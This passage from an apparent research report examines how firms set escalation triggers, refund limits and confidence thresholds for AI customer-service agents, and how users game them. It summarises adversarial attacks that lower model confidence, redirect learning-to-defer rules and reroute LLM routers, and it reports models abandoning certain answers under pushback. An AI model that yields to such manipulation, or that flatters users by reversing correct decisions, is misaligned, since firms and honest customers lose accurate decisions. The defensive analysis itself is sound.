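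Wang and colleagues did not separate feigned anger from real anger, so their experiment cannot show whether feigning it gets a customer better service. If their explanation is right and workers give up because customers reach them late in the conversation, a customer who feigns anger from his first message might avoid this by reaching a worker before the conversation has gone badly. He would then get better service than a sincerely angry customer who had spent ten minutes trying to cooperate with the agent.

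Wang and colleagues compared escalated chats with chats that a human handled throughout, but a pretender chooses between a human and staying with the agent. Customers who stayed with the agent gave ratings almost as far below their matches as customers in emotional escalations did. The study measured duration, repeat contacts and ratings, so it doesn't show whether angry customers got larger refunds.

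### Whether anger wins money and teaches people to complain

Glikson and colleagues did measure compensation, but only as payments that participants recommended in experiments. In the first experiment, 157 business students in Israel and Singapore played a bank employee answering one of the two versions of the complaint. Students in Israel recommended an average of $259 for the angrier customer and $132 for the milder one. Students in Singapore did the opposite, recommending $76 for the angrier customer and $218 for the milder one.

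The researchers attribute the difference to power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of power. They repeated the test with 131 American business students and measured each student's power distance. Those who scored low gave $129 to the angrier customer and $67 to the milder one, while those who scored high gave $87 to the angrier customer and $166 to the milder one. Low scorers gave the angrier customer more because they found him threatening, and high scorers gave him less because they found him inappropriate.

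In the last experiment, 65 American service workers read that customers of a firm had no power to harm its staff, then considered a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee. Most of them scored low on power distance, like the workers who had rewarded anger before. This time they gave the angrier customer $20.62 and the milder one $27.72. The sample was small and the bank was imaginary, but the result suggests that a firm can reduce the reward for anger without changing its detector, by making staff feel safe from complaints about them.

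None of these experiments included a calm customer, so they show only the effect of more anger compared with less. Glikson and colleagues cite earlier research on negotiation in which mild and moderate anger won more concessions than no anger or a lot of it. According to B&T's *Aussie Study*, researchers at the University of Sydney found that complaints were more likely to succeed when they were polite and included plenty of supporting detail. A customer faking anger can exaggerate freely if he only has to convince the AI agent, but if a person decides on the money, too much anger may get him less.

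*The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease* (Ma, Sun and Kekre, 2015) provides better field evidence on whether responding to one complaint encourages the next. It examines what customers of a large American telecommunications firm wrote about it on Twitter and how the firm responded. The researchers followed 714 active users from February to December 2010, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *How to Deal With That Irate Tweeting Customer* (2015). Their statistical model separated a customer's underlying attitude to the firm, which could be negative, neutral or positive, from the decision to post a complaint.

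Help from the firm improved customers' attitudes, which made complaints less likely. But it also taught them that complaining got attention, so they were more likely to complain again than customers with the same attitude who had not complained. The first effect was larger, and helping was still worthwhile. However, the study shows that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how customers feel once they have learned that complaints get results. A firm that tracks how often its anger trigger fires would have the same problem.

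The later study *Does active service intervention drive more complaints on social media* (Sun and Gao, 2021) also finds that responses cause more complaints, but it attributes the increase to people who saw others getting help and learned that the channel existed. This casts doubt on the idea that customers become habitual complainers. The extra work for staff is the same either way, but the explanation matters for design because customers who have just discovered a way to get help may well need it, and a stricter trigger would turn them away along with people who are pretending.

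Neither study tested whether people exaggerated. Both examined public posts, which other customers can see, whereas chats with an AI agent are private. Customers therefore have to learn what works from their own attempts or from advice that others share. The evidence supports only the conclusion that people use a channel more when it has worked. That is a good reason for companies not to make better offers when anger triggers an escalation, but the studies don't estimate how many customers would feign anger to get them.

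### Deciding from the state of the conversation

A firm can base escalation on what has happened in the conversation so far instead of on one word or one burst of anger. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a live customer service system that works this way, with escalation as "a state-qualified outcome rather than a single-turn keyword decision".

On each turn, a language model labels the customer's intent and may signal that the case seems to need a human. This signal doesn't transfer the customer. Ordinary program code keeps a record of the conversation, including counts of the clarifying questions the agent has asked and of the customer's requests for a human. After every turn it updates the record:

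new state = *F*(old state, signal, agent's action, topic)

Fixed rules then determine from the state whether to escalate. The state resets when the topic changes, so requests about one problem don't count towards another. Because the language model can only propose an escalation, a customer who gets it to do so with a single message still has to satisfy the rules.

Counting requests does little to separate honest customers from pretenders. Suppose reaching a human is worth 6 points to a customer, and each request takes away 1 point in time and irritation. Requiring three requests instead of one takes another 2 points from everyone who gets through, and it stops only people who value reaching a human at less than 3 points. The rule screens well only if those who need a human are also the most persistent, and someone in distress may give up before someone trying to get a discount.

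The state is more useful when it includes events that the customer can't produce just by typing, such as a failed payment in the firm's records or a standard solution that the agent has already tried without success. Anger that follows a recorded failure is more believable than the same anger in an opening message. Someone faking anger could still cause failures by rejecting every solution, but that would take longer. The designer has to decide which failures count, and should let a single serious one trigger escalation immediately so that customers don't have to go through several before getting help.

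In a review after launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of sessions with Wu and colleagues' system accurate, compared with 79.00% for the older system. The review didn't measure escalation decisions separately. The researchers say they have not yet fully labelled which actions were correct. They don't report the thresholds in the rules, and they didn't test the system with customers who were trying to game it. The argument that state-based escalation resists gaming is therefore based on its design and not yet on measured results.

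### Asking about the problem before the transfer

When a customer asks for a person or sounds angry, the agent can ask what the problem is and base the transfer decision on his answer rather than his tone. An honest customer only has to describe what happened, which helps the firm choose the right team and saves him from repeating himself. Someone gaming the trigger has to invent a problem that fits his account, and the firm may be able to check whether it is real.

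NatWest's agent is a high-stakes example of this approach. It talks to customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, asks targeted questions and sorts each case into one of those categories or marks it inconclusive. Atreya and colleagues tested it with simulated customers built from about 3,000 past cases. The best version improved sorting accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's older phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the improvement was 16%.

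These tests show that questions can improve routing, but not that they expose pretenders, since the simulated customers imitated people with real cases. Repeated questions also become an obstacle. Firms have an incentive to allow this because every customer who gives up looks like a saving, although laws on access to a human may restrict it. One question is a reasonable limit for customers who have clearly asked for a person. If they decline to answer, the agent should transfer them anyway, and the firm loses only some information about where to send them.

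### Telling customers early that a human is available

A firm can also keep some customers from becoming angry. In *Chatbots and service failure*, Huang and Dootson (2022) studied how customers react to a chatbot's failure depending on when they learn that a human employee can help. According to the Queensland University of Technology, where Dootson works, customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned this after the failure than if they learned it early.

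Many anger triggers cause this late disclosure. By default, for example, Fin offers a human when the customer shows frustration. If the customer didn't know that a human was available, the offer may annoy him, because he has just struggled with a machine needlessly. Early disclosure also makes feigning anger less attractive, since the customer knows he can simply ask for a person.

However, early disclosure made aggression more likely among customers who felt that they were participating a lot in the service. QUT suggests that these customers value a relationship with the firm, and may take an early mention of staff as a sign that the firm could have given them a person from the start but chose not to. A firm whose customers expect personal service, such as a private bank, might therefore do better to start with a human.

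Early disclosure will probably also increase plain requests, some of them needless. Fin's warning that most people accept an offer of a human supports this, though customers are less likely to use a standing option they have to ask for than an offer they only have to accept. Getting more open requests in return for less anger, feigned or real, is usually a good trade, because staff can deal with calm customers more easily and the records show more accurately why people wanted a human. A firm with very few staff may not be able to handle the extra requests.

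### People in real distress

The main objection to weakening anger triggers is that some angry customers are in serious trouble. A person who has lost his savings to a scam may write furiously but never ask for a human. If the agent treats his anger as a possible trick and continues its usual routine, it fails a customer who urgently needs help.

Current agents are also not good at handling angry people on their own. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 15 language models into conversations with simulated users and tracked how upset the user was after each turn. In one group of 64 scenarios, the user put pressure on the model, which had to hold a boundary while staying warm. A score of 0 meant the user ended up as upset as at the start, and 100 meant a realistic good outcome. All 15 models scored below zero, from −2.4 to −21.4, although most did well at comforting users whose troubles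 had an outside cause. Newer models may do better, and extra training raised the weakest model's score to 0.2. Still, a firm that keeps angry customers with its agent longer should expect some of them to get angrier.

One reply is that the agent can ask about distress. Anger is a poor guide to whether someone is in danger, and a short question about what has happened, or whether the customer is safe, is a better one. At NatWest, a separate language model checks for signs of vulnerability and guides customers who show them to a more suitable route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Atreya and colleagues report above 90% for both precision (the share of escalations that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted cases that the system caught).

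These rates come from tests on a set of trigger phrases, so they show that the system recognises such language, but not that it can tell true statements from false ones. Someone faking distress can answer a question about their safety as easily as they can type an angry sentence. Asking such questions improves the help that distressed people get, but does much less to stop people who are faking.

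For this group the firm should usually accept that weakness. If missing a person in danger is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation, the earlier break-even formula, *w*/(1 + *w*), implies that the firm should make such a trigger harder to set off only if it believes that more than about 95% of the people who set it off are pretending. It can make pretending less attractive by sending these cases to staff who can protect an account or call for help but cannot offer discounts.

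A trigger for distress also has to reach people who don't sound distressed. *When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that some users respond to a chatbot's failure by seeking support or trying to solve the problem, while others accept the failure or withdraw. Those who accept it or withdraw may never write an angry word, so a sentiment trigger of any design would miss them. The agent can reach some of them by asking every customer who reports a high-risk problem, such as fraud, whether they need a person.

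## Setting limits on refund size

A refund limit is harder to game than a trigger based on tone, because a customer can fake anger by typing a few words but loses money by staying under the limit. If he wants $70 and the agent can refund at most $50 without human review, he has to give up $20 to avoid review. This holds only if the limit covers all his claims together. When a limit applies to each claim separately, as many do, he can collect the full $70 through several smaller claims.

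### Where the limit comes from

Firms let an agent pay small refunds alone because checking them costs more than it saves. Suppose a review costs *r*, including staff time and the irritation of honest customers who have to wait. If a share *p* of claims are false and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, reviewing a claim for an amount *a* saves *p* × *d* × *a* on average. The right limit is the amount at which this saving equals the cost:

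*L* = *r* / (*p* × *d*)

If a review costs $4, 10% of claims are false, and reviewers catch 80% of the false claims, the limit is $4 / (0.1 × 0.8) = $50.

Real limits can be much lower. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who handle refunds for online sellers and marketplaces. One marketplace worker said staff approved nearly all requests for refunds of up to 20 yuan (about $2.80) where the buyer kept the goods, and wrote the money off as an internal loss.

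The formula treats the share of false claims as fixed, but that share depends on the limit. If dishonest customers learn that the agent pays up to $50 and the false share below the limit rises to 20%, the same formula gives a limit of $25. The false share above $50 falls, because some dishonest customers now claim $50 or less. A designer who estimates fraud only from the cases her staff review will conclude that it is rare and mistakenly raise the limit. She also needs to check a sample of the claims that the agent paid.

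### Claims that gather below the limit

Suppose an agent pays claims of up to $50 and sends larger ones to reviewers, who catch 80% of false claims. A customer with a false claim for $120 can expect $24 on average from review, but the agent will pay him $50 if he reduces the claim to that amount. Anyone with a false claim between $50 and $250 gains on average by doing the same. Honest customers also reduce their claims to the limit, but only when they are owed slightly more. Someone owed $53 may ask for $50 if avoiding a delay is worth $3 to him.

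The result is bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a threshold, usually with too few on the other side. A histogram shows it. The designer counts claims in narrow bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the limit, and uses the curve to estimate how many claims each band near the limit would otherwise contain. In this invented example the limit is $50:

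| Size of claim | Claims expected from the curve | Actual claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.01–45 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $45.01–50 | 180 | 300 | +120 |
| $50.01–55 | 160 | 90 | −70 |
| $55.01–60 | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| $60.01–65 | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| $65.01–70 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The 120 extra claims below the limit match the 120 missing above it, so customers probably lowered about 40% of the claims in the $45.01–50 band from amounts above the limit. The histogram can't show which ones, or how many are false. A firm that refused $49 claims on this evidence would refuse refunds to many honest customers.

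Prices can also make refunds bunch just under $50, because shops sell many things for $49.99. To check for this, the designer can compare the histogram with one from before the limit existed, or move the limit to $60 for a few weeks. Bunching caused by the limit will then move to just under $60 instead of staying just under $50.

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue and puts more resources into verifying their transactions. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) shows that some firms keep their reported revenue just below this threshold to avoid the scrutiny. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used financial statements from nearly every Spanish firm for 1999 to 2007 and estimated that these firms cut their reported revenue by €101,000, or 1.7%, on average.

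Firms responded more strongly in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, which suggests that they avoid scrutiny most where it is likely to uncover something. If the same is true of refunds, a large cluster of requests below the limit may form partly because customers think the human reviewers are good at their job.

### One large claim made as several small ones

A customer can collect more by splitting a false claim than by reducing it. The customer with the false $120 claim can file three $40 claims, each below the $50 per-claim limit, and collect the whole amount. These claims look harmless in a histogram of individual claims because $40 isn't close to the limit.

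A running total adds up an account's refunds over a period, and the agent sends a claim to a human if it would take the total over the limit. With a limit of $50, the agent pays the first $40 claim. The second would bring the total to $80, so it goes to a human, who can see both claims together. This reduces the unreviewed loss from $120 to $40.

A recent Shanghai police case, reported by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻 in *利用漏洞 一女子近3个月“仅退款”399件商品* (2026), shows how far small refund claims can add up without a limit. A woman asked a supermarket for her money back on fruit she hadn't liked, and it paid quickly and let her keep the fruit. After learning that the shop seldom collected cheap goods, she made more than 120 claims on 399 items in under three months, for over 8,000 yuan. Staff became suspicious because she kept buying products she said she disliked.

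The other case, in Xi'an, lasted three years. The magazine 中国新闻周刊, in *女子在盒马下单，400多次全部申请“仅退款”被刑拘* (2026), reports that a customer of the grocer Hema made over 400 refund claims, totalling about 17,000 yuan. That is roughly 42 yuan a claim and 470 yuan a month. A monthly total could have caught this early if all the orders had been under one account. But a running total depends on the firm recognising the same customer, and she often changed her phone number and delivery address. When Hema's app stopped taking her orders, she bought from its shops on other platforms. Police connected the orders through their timing and contents.

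### What a running total costs frequent customers

Honest customers who order frequently reach a limit on total refunds sooner because they have more orders that go wrong. Suppose every order is worth $40, 5% of orders go wrong, and customers claim a refund only when one does. The table compares a $50 limit that resets once a year with one that resets every four weeks.

| | $50 a year | $50 every four weeks |
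|---|---|---|
| Chance that a monthly customer has an honest claim reviewed within a year | 12% | 0% |
| Chance that a weekly customer does | 74% | 17% |
| Most that a dishonest account can collect in a year without review | $50 | $650 |

Under the yearly total, a human reviews nearly two-thirds of the weekly customer's honest claims, although she is as honest as the monthly customer and worth more to the firm. The shorter period avoids most of these reviews, but it lets a patient cheat collect 13 times as much as the yearly total does.

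A better fix is to let the total grow with what the customer buys. Suppose the agent pays up to $50 a year or 9% of the customer's spending over the past year, whichever is larger, and refunded orders don't count as spending. An established weekly customer can then make four $40 claims before a human looks at one. Her chance of a review falls to 12%, the same as the monthly customer's. A dishonest customer can get the higher total only by spending a lot on goods that he doesn't get refunded.

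### "Refund only" in Chinese e-commerce

The most extensive experience with paying small claims without review comes from "refund only", a rule on China's online marketplaces, not from an AI agent. The rule let buyers get their money back and keep the goods. According to TechNode, Pinduoduo, a marketplace known for low prices, introduced it in 2021, at first for perishable goods. The reasoning was the same as for any refund limit, because returning a cheap item can cost more than the item is worth, and nobody can resell returned fruit, as 路 and 隋 (2026) explain in *“仅退款”换马甲？*, an article for China National Radio's website.

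Pinduoduo then extended the rule to many more orders, and its rivals copied it to keep their customers. Yicai's *Chinese E-Retailers Taobao, JD.Com Follow Pinduoduo to Offer Returnless Refunds* dates Taobao's and JD.com's versions to December 2023. Douyin and Kuaishou had versions too. By then the rule covered all kinds of goods, so the original argument about shipping costs no longer applied to many of the refunds.

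Some buyers exploited refund-only policies. A Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA described social media groups that charged $4 to $40 to teach people how to get these refunds. A seller of make-up samples told Nikkei that refund-only requests came to about 5% of her sales on Pinduoduo. She had fewer on Taobao, where she sold the same products, so quality alone is unlikely to explain the requests. In *How 'Refund Only' Policies and Shipping Insurance Are Undermining Merchants*, Bao (2024) quotes a seller who discounted a fan to 9.9 yuan and had more than 20 refund-only claims in 200 orders.

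These accounts come from aggrieved sellers, and the overall scale was probably smaller. China Internet Watch found that even among merchants who complained publicly, refund-only orders were a single-digit percentage of the total. The Nikkei Asia article cites a survey of more than 2,000 sellers in which 8% said that about 80% of their orders ended in refund-only claims. It is hard to believe that so many businesses had that rate and were still trading. Some refund-only claims were also legitimate, because some of the fruit was rotten.

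Refunds without returns can still wipe out the profit of a seller with thin margins, even if they affect only a small share of orders. A fruit seller told Zhang and colleagues that he made about 1 yuan of profit per order. If his orders average 20 yuan, each refund without a return costs him the 19 yuan he spent on the order. He makes no profit if 5% of his orders are refunded this way.

### How the marketplaces repaired the rule

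Taobao first tried giving good sellers more say over refunds. From August 2024, when a buyer wanted a refund from a well-rated shop without returning the goods, Taobao left the two sides to negotiate instead of stepping in first. The shop needed a score of 4.8 or higher, according to EqualOcean's *Alibaba's 1688 Cancels "Refund Without Goods Return" Starting from Late March*. Jiang and Cao's *Alibaba pushes back on excessive ‘refund without return’ requests to protect merchants* reports that Taobao said it rejected more than 400,000 unreasonable requests a day over the next two months. Taobao decided which requests were unreasonable, and didn't say how many of the rejected buyers had a real complaint.

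Independent evidence on this kind of fix is favourable but mixed. Lin compared sellers before and after a leading marketplace gave highly rated sellers authority over these refunds. Those sellers rejected opportunistic requests more often and improved their service, but negotiating with buyers took more effort.

The marketplaces went further in April 2025, when Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou put new rules out for public comment (Caixin, *E-Commerce Giants’ Refund U-Turn*, 2025). *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025) describes the change as a complete withdrawal of "refund only", with sellers handling the requests instead. Since February 2026, a national regulation has also banned marketplaces from forcing sellers to give refunds without returns.

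A durian seller told 路 and 隋 that marketplaces now call the practice "refund first", and that such cases still make up 3% to 4% of his monthly trade, about the same as before the regulation. *买家恶意“仅退款”、商家跨省维权难，“薅羊毛”乱象如何破解？* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports that Pinduoduo, Taobao and Kuaishou give sellers 36 hours to respond to a refund request, after which the refund may go through by default. If a firm lets its agent pay whenever staff are slow to review a claim, it has, in effect, no refund limit at busy times.

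### What carries over to AI agents

The abuse rates from China are weak evidence about a firm that pays for its own refunds. The marketplaces there decided the refunds but sellers usually paid for them, so a marketplace gained loyal buyers from a generous rule and bore little of the loss. The formula for the limit works only if the same party pays for both reviews and false claims. A firm that pays for its own refunds has a stronger reason to set the limit carefully, but one that runs an agent for other sellers could repeat the marketplaces' mistake.

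Customers' behaviour is more likely to carry over to AI agents. The Shanghai buyer needed only one easy refund to learn what the shop would accept, and customers would learn just as quickly what an AI agent with a fixed limit accepts.

In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Wu and colleagues did use an AI agent, in an experiment with nearly one million customers of a global marketplace. Some customers could keep the product and receive a partial refund decided by AI, while the others had to return it for a full refund. The marketplace paid out more in refunds, but it spent less on processing and customers bought more afterwards, so its profits rose. Customers with the AI option also showed signs of strategic behaviour. A policy can therefore be profitable despite some gaming, and a firm that tried to eliminate the gaming could lose more than it saved. A partial refund also limits the reward for a false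 claim, because the claimant still pays for part of the product.

### Choosing between four designs

A fixed limit per claim is the easiest to explain and run, and it suits a firm whose customers rarely buy twice. If customers order regularly, they can split a large claim into smaller ones that each stay under the limit, so a running total of each customer's refunds is usually worth the extra record-keeping.

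Limits can also depend on an account's history. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese marketplaces approved the first few refund requests from a normal account directly and sent those from frequent claimants to staff. This spares most honest customers a staff review, but it is dangerous to treat an account with no history as one with a good history. The durian seller 路 and 隋 interviewed lost 190.71 yuan to a buyer who later admitted to the police that the photograph of mouldy fruit sent with the claim was fake. The marketplace told the seller it had trusted the photograph because the buyer's account was new and had no record of malicious refunds.

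Giving new accounts a low limit closes this gap, but it also restricts honest newcomers and gives cheats a reason to build up or borrow accounts with a good record. Several of the sellers' complaints raise a more basic problem, which is that a customer's record doesn't show what condition the durian was in.

The last option replaces the jump at the limit with a gradual rise in the chance of review. For example, the chance could rise by 1% for every dollar claimed, up to certainty at $100. Cutting a claim from $51 to $50 then lowers the chance by only one percentage point, so users have no reason to cluster their claims at any particular amount. But users can still gain by splitting a claim. A single claim for $120 always goes to a human, while each of three $40 claims has a 60% chance of avoiding review.

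| Design | Paid without review on three false $40 claims | Easiest way round it | Honest customers who bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per claim | $120 | Splitting the claim | Those with one large claim |
| $50 running total | $40 | Using several accounts | Those who order often |
| $0 for new accounts, $50 per claim for established ones | $0 or $120 | Acquiring an established account | New customers |
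| Chance of review rises by 1% per dollar of each claim | $72 on average | Making many tiny claims | Those with large claims, and some with small ones by bad luck |

The designs work better in combination. If the chance of review rises with the account's running total instead of the single claim, the three $40 claims face chances of 40%, 80% and 100%. The average amount paid without review falls to $32, less than under the fixed running total, and customers still have no reason to keep claims just below a particular amount. But a customer with one honest $40 claim now has a 40% chance of a review she would not have faced under the fixed running total. At $4 a review, each such claim costs an average of $1.60 more, so a firm with few dishonest customers would do better to keep the fixed running total and let it grow with spending.

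## Using the agent's confidence as a trigger

A refund limit treats two $40 claims alike, even if the agent has clear evidence for one and is guessing about the other. A trigger based on the agent's confidence can separate them. Its weakness is that this confidence usually depends on text the user wrote.

### Weighing an error against a review

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for such a trigger from two costs. A review by a human costs *r*. If the agent acts on its own, it costs the firm nothing when it is right and *e* when it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability *p* therefore costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average when it acts, and it should escalate when this is more than the review:

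(1 − *p*) × *e* > *r*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *r*/*e*

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 90%. At 85% confidence, acting without review costs $7.50 on average, which is more than the review, but at 95% it costs only $2.50.

The confidence threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 75% for a $20 error and 99% for a $500 error, and an error that costs less than $5 never justifies a review. A firm that uses one threshold for every case will therefore review too many small cases and too few large ones.

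The rule assumes that the human is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for mistakes after the handover, which changes the threshold to *q* − *r*/*e*, where *q* is the probability that whoever takes over decides correctly. Shaikh derives this for a small model that hands work to a larger one, but it also applies to a human reviewer. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, the threshold in the $50 example falls from 90% to 85%. Neither version accounts for users who change their behavior in response to the rule, and the earlier results on abstention imply that such users can raise or lower the best threshold.

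### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, in 60% of the cases where it reports 60%, and so on. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and average the differences.

A firm can tolerate a small constant bias in an agent's confidence but not a large one, because the loss grows faster than the bias. The bias shifts the agent's effective threshold. With a 90% threshold, an agent that overstates its confidence by 5 points will act on cases where it is right as little as 85% of the time, and the worst of these cost $2.50 more than a review. If it overstates its confidence by 20 points, it will act on cases where it is right as little as 70% of the time, and the worst cost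 $10 more. The larger bias also affects four times as many cases if they are spread evenly, so the total loss is sixteen times as large.

Even perfect calibration isn't enough to make confidence a useful trigger. An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases need a human. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

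### Where the estimate comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this stated confidence with the probabilities that 30 models assigned to their own answers. The average correlation across individual cases was only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Models trained to follow instructions, as customer service agents are, had a higher calibration error than the versions without that training (0.287 against 0.191). Stated confidence also tended to cluster at the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell easy cases from hard ones.

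A firm with access to the model's outputs can compute a confidence score instead of asking the model for one. It can use the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or sample several answers and check how far they agree in meaning. However, the probability of an answer depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 and the AUROC 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, compared with 0.732 and 0.757 when it followed the full prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so a computed score can be better or worse than asking the model, depending on how the firm computes it.

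The firm can also train a separate rule to allocate cases, an approach called learning to defer. The rule uses past cases to predict whether the agent or a particular human will do best on a new one. Unlike a confidence score, it can account for the humans' weaknesses. It needs performance records for both the agent and the humans, which a firm with a new agent doesn't have.

### How eight models decide when to escalate

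A firm can also let the language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well this works with eight models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. In the main tasks, the models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

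The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when certain to be right. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. Nobody had told the models how bad errors and reviews really were, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced one model with the other would change its escalation policy without meaning to.

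The study then treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold. Without help, GPT-5-mini made the better choice in 64.7% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in 62.0%. Telling the models this weighting and letting them reason for longer raised these figures to 87.1% and 78.8%. Telling the Qwen model the weighting without extra reasoning hardly helped.

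Further training worked best. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the case, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which was not part of its training. But it had not learned to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the statement of accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

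The models often estimated that accuracy poorly, and were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. An agent with the same pattern could pass a calibration test that pools all its cases and still approve doubtful refunds and escalate simple address changes, so a firm has to test each type of case separately.

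### How a user's wording changes confidence

An agent learns about most cases from what the user tells it, so users can change its confidence by changing what they say. They can lower it to reach a human or raise it to get an automatic refund.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) shows most directly that an attacker can lower a model's stated confidence. Changes designed to preserve a question's meaning reduced average confidence by up to 30%, though many also altered the model's answer. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. The attacks relied on seeing the confidence score after each attempt, whereas a customer usually sees only whether the agent escalates.

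Confidence can rise for equally poor reasons. In the comparison of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, approval and irrelevant text all raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal probabilities. Contrary advice can lower confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models stuck to their first answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers.

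A persistent user can also change the agent's answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B changed its answer after pushback on 48.9% of the medical diagnosis questions about which it had been completely certain. A trigger that checks confidence only once, before the user objects, would miss these reversals. The firm could recalculate confidence after every turn and escalate when the agent reverses a decision without new evidence, but this would give users who want a human another way to reach one.

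Ordinary differences in phrasing probably matter much less. In *Look It Up* (2025), confidence scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across two ways of asking for them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that confidence stayed fairly stable when prompts were reworded slightly, though less so for smaller models. Both tests varied the instructions around a question, not a customer's account of a problem, and nobody was trying to distort the result.

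A high threshold makes this trigger easier to set off than to avoid. If the agent escalates cases when its confidence is below 90%, a user whose routine case scores 95% has to lower the score by just over 5 points to reach a human, while a user whose doubtful claim scores 60% has to raise it by 30 points to avoid one. This protection against avoiding review disappears if the agent is overconfident and already gives doubtful claims a score close to 90%.

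### Attacks on learning to defer

A separately trained rule doesn't depend on what the agent states about itself, but users can still influence its inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that score every available decision-maker and send the case to the one with the highest score. It considers attackers who want to cause any wrong allocation, so that the system makes more errors, and attackers who want to send cases to a chosen expert, such as a specialist who shares the fee for each case with them. Users who game an escalation trigger have the second aim, because they want a particular decision-maker, either a human or the agent.

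Montreuil and colleagues propose a training method called SARD. Standard training only penalises a rule for allocating past cases badly. SARD adds a penalty for scores that change too much when someone slightly alters the input:

training loss = allocation loss + *ν* × (largest change in the gaps between scores that a small alteration can cause)

The designer chooses *ν*. A higher value makes the rule harder to push, but also less responsive to small differences that matter.

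Finding the rule that makes the fewest errors under the worst possible alterations is computationally intractable, so SARD minimises an easier substitute objective. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rule close to the best on the substitute is also close to the best on the real objective. This guarantee covers only alterations up to a fixed size, and even the best rule may still make many errors.

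They tested the method on image classification with an AI model and three simulated experts, one of them weak.

| | Accuracy with standard training | Accuracy with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that causes any wrong allocation | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy when nobody attacks and gains 32.6 when somebody tries to cause any wrong allocation. On accuracy alone, it is worth using if such attacks affect more than about 15% of cases, or about 10% for attacks that favour the weak expert. The loss without an attack was smaller in two other tests. In detecting objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and 39.0 under attack, while standard training scored 44.4 and 9.7. In predicting house prices, SARD lost no accuracy.

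These attacks made tiny numerical changes to the input without changing the case itself. A customer can instead lie about the facts of the case. A rule can't ignore those claims, because an honest customer with the same story might need a different decision-maker. The lie may also mislead the human who receives the case. Robust training therefore helps against odd phrasing that changes who decides the case, but not against a plausible lie.

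### Evidence from routers and cascades

Systems that divide work between cheap and expensive language models face a similar problem, with the expensive model in the role of the human who receives an escalation. A router chooses a model for each query before either answers. A cascade runs the cheap model first, then determines whether to pass the query on.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked four routers that choose between a cheap and an expensive model. On school mathematics questions, attackers who could see the routers' scores moved 86% to 99% of the queries meant for the cheap model to the expensive one. They moved 10% to 95% of queries the other way, depending on the router. The researchers suggest that merely adding text makes a query look more complex, which makes it harder to pass off a query as simple. If the same is true of customer service, users will find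 it easier to make a routine case look difficult than a difficult one look routine.

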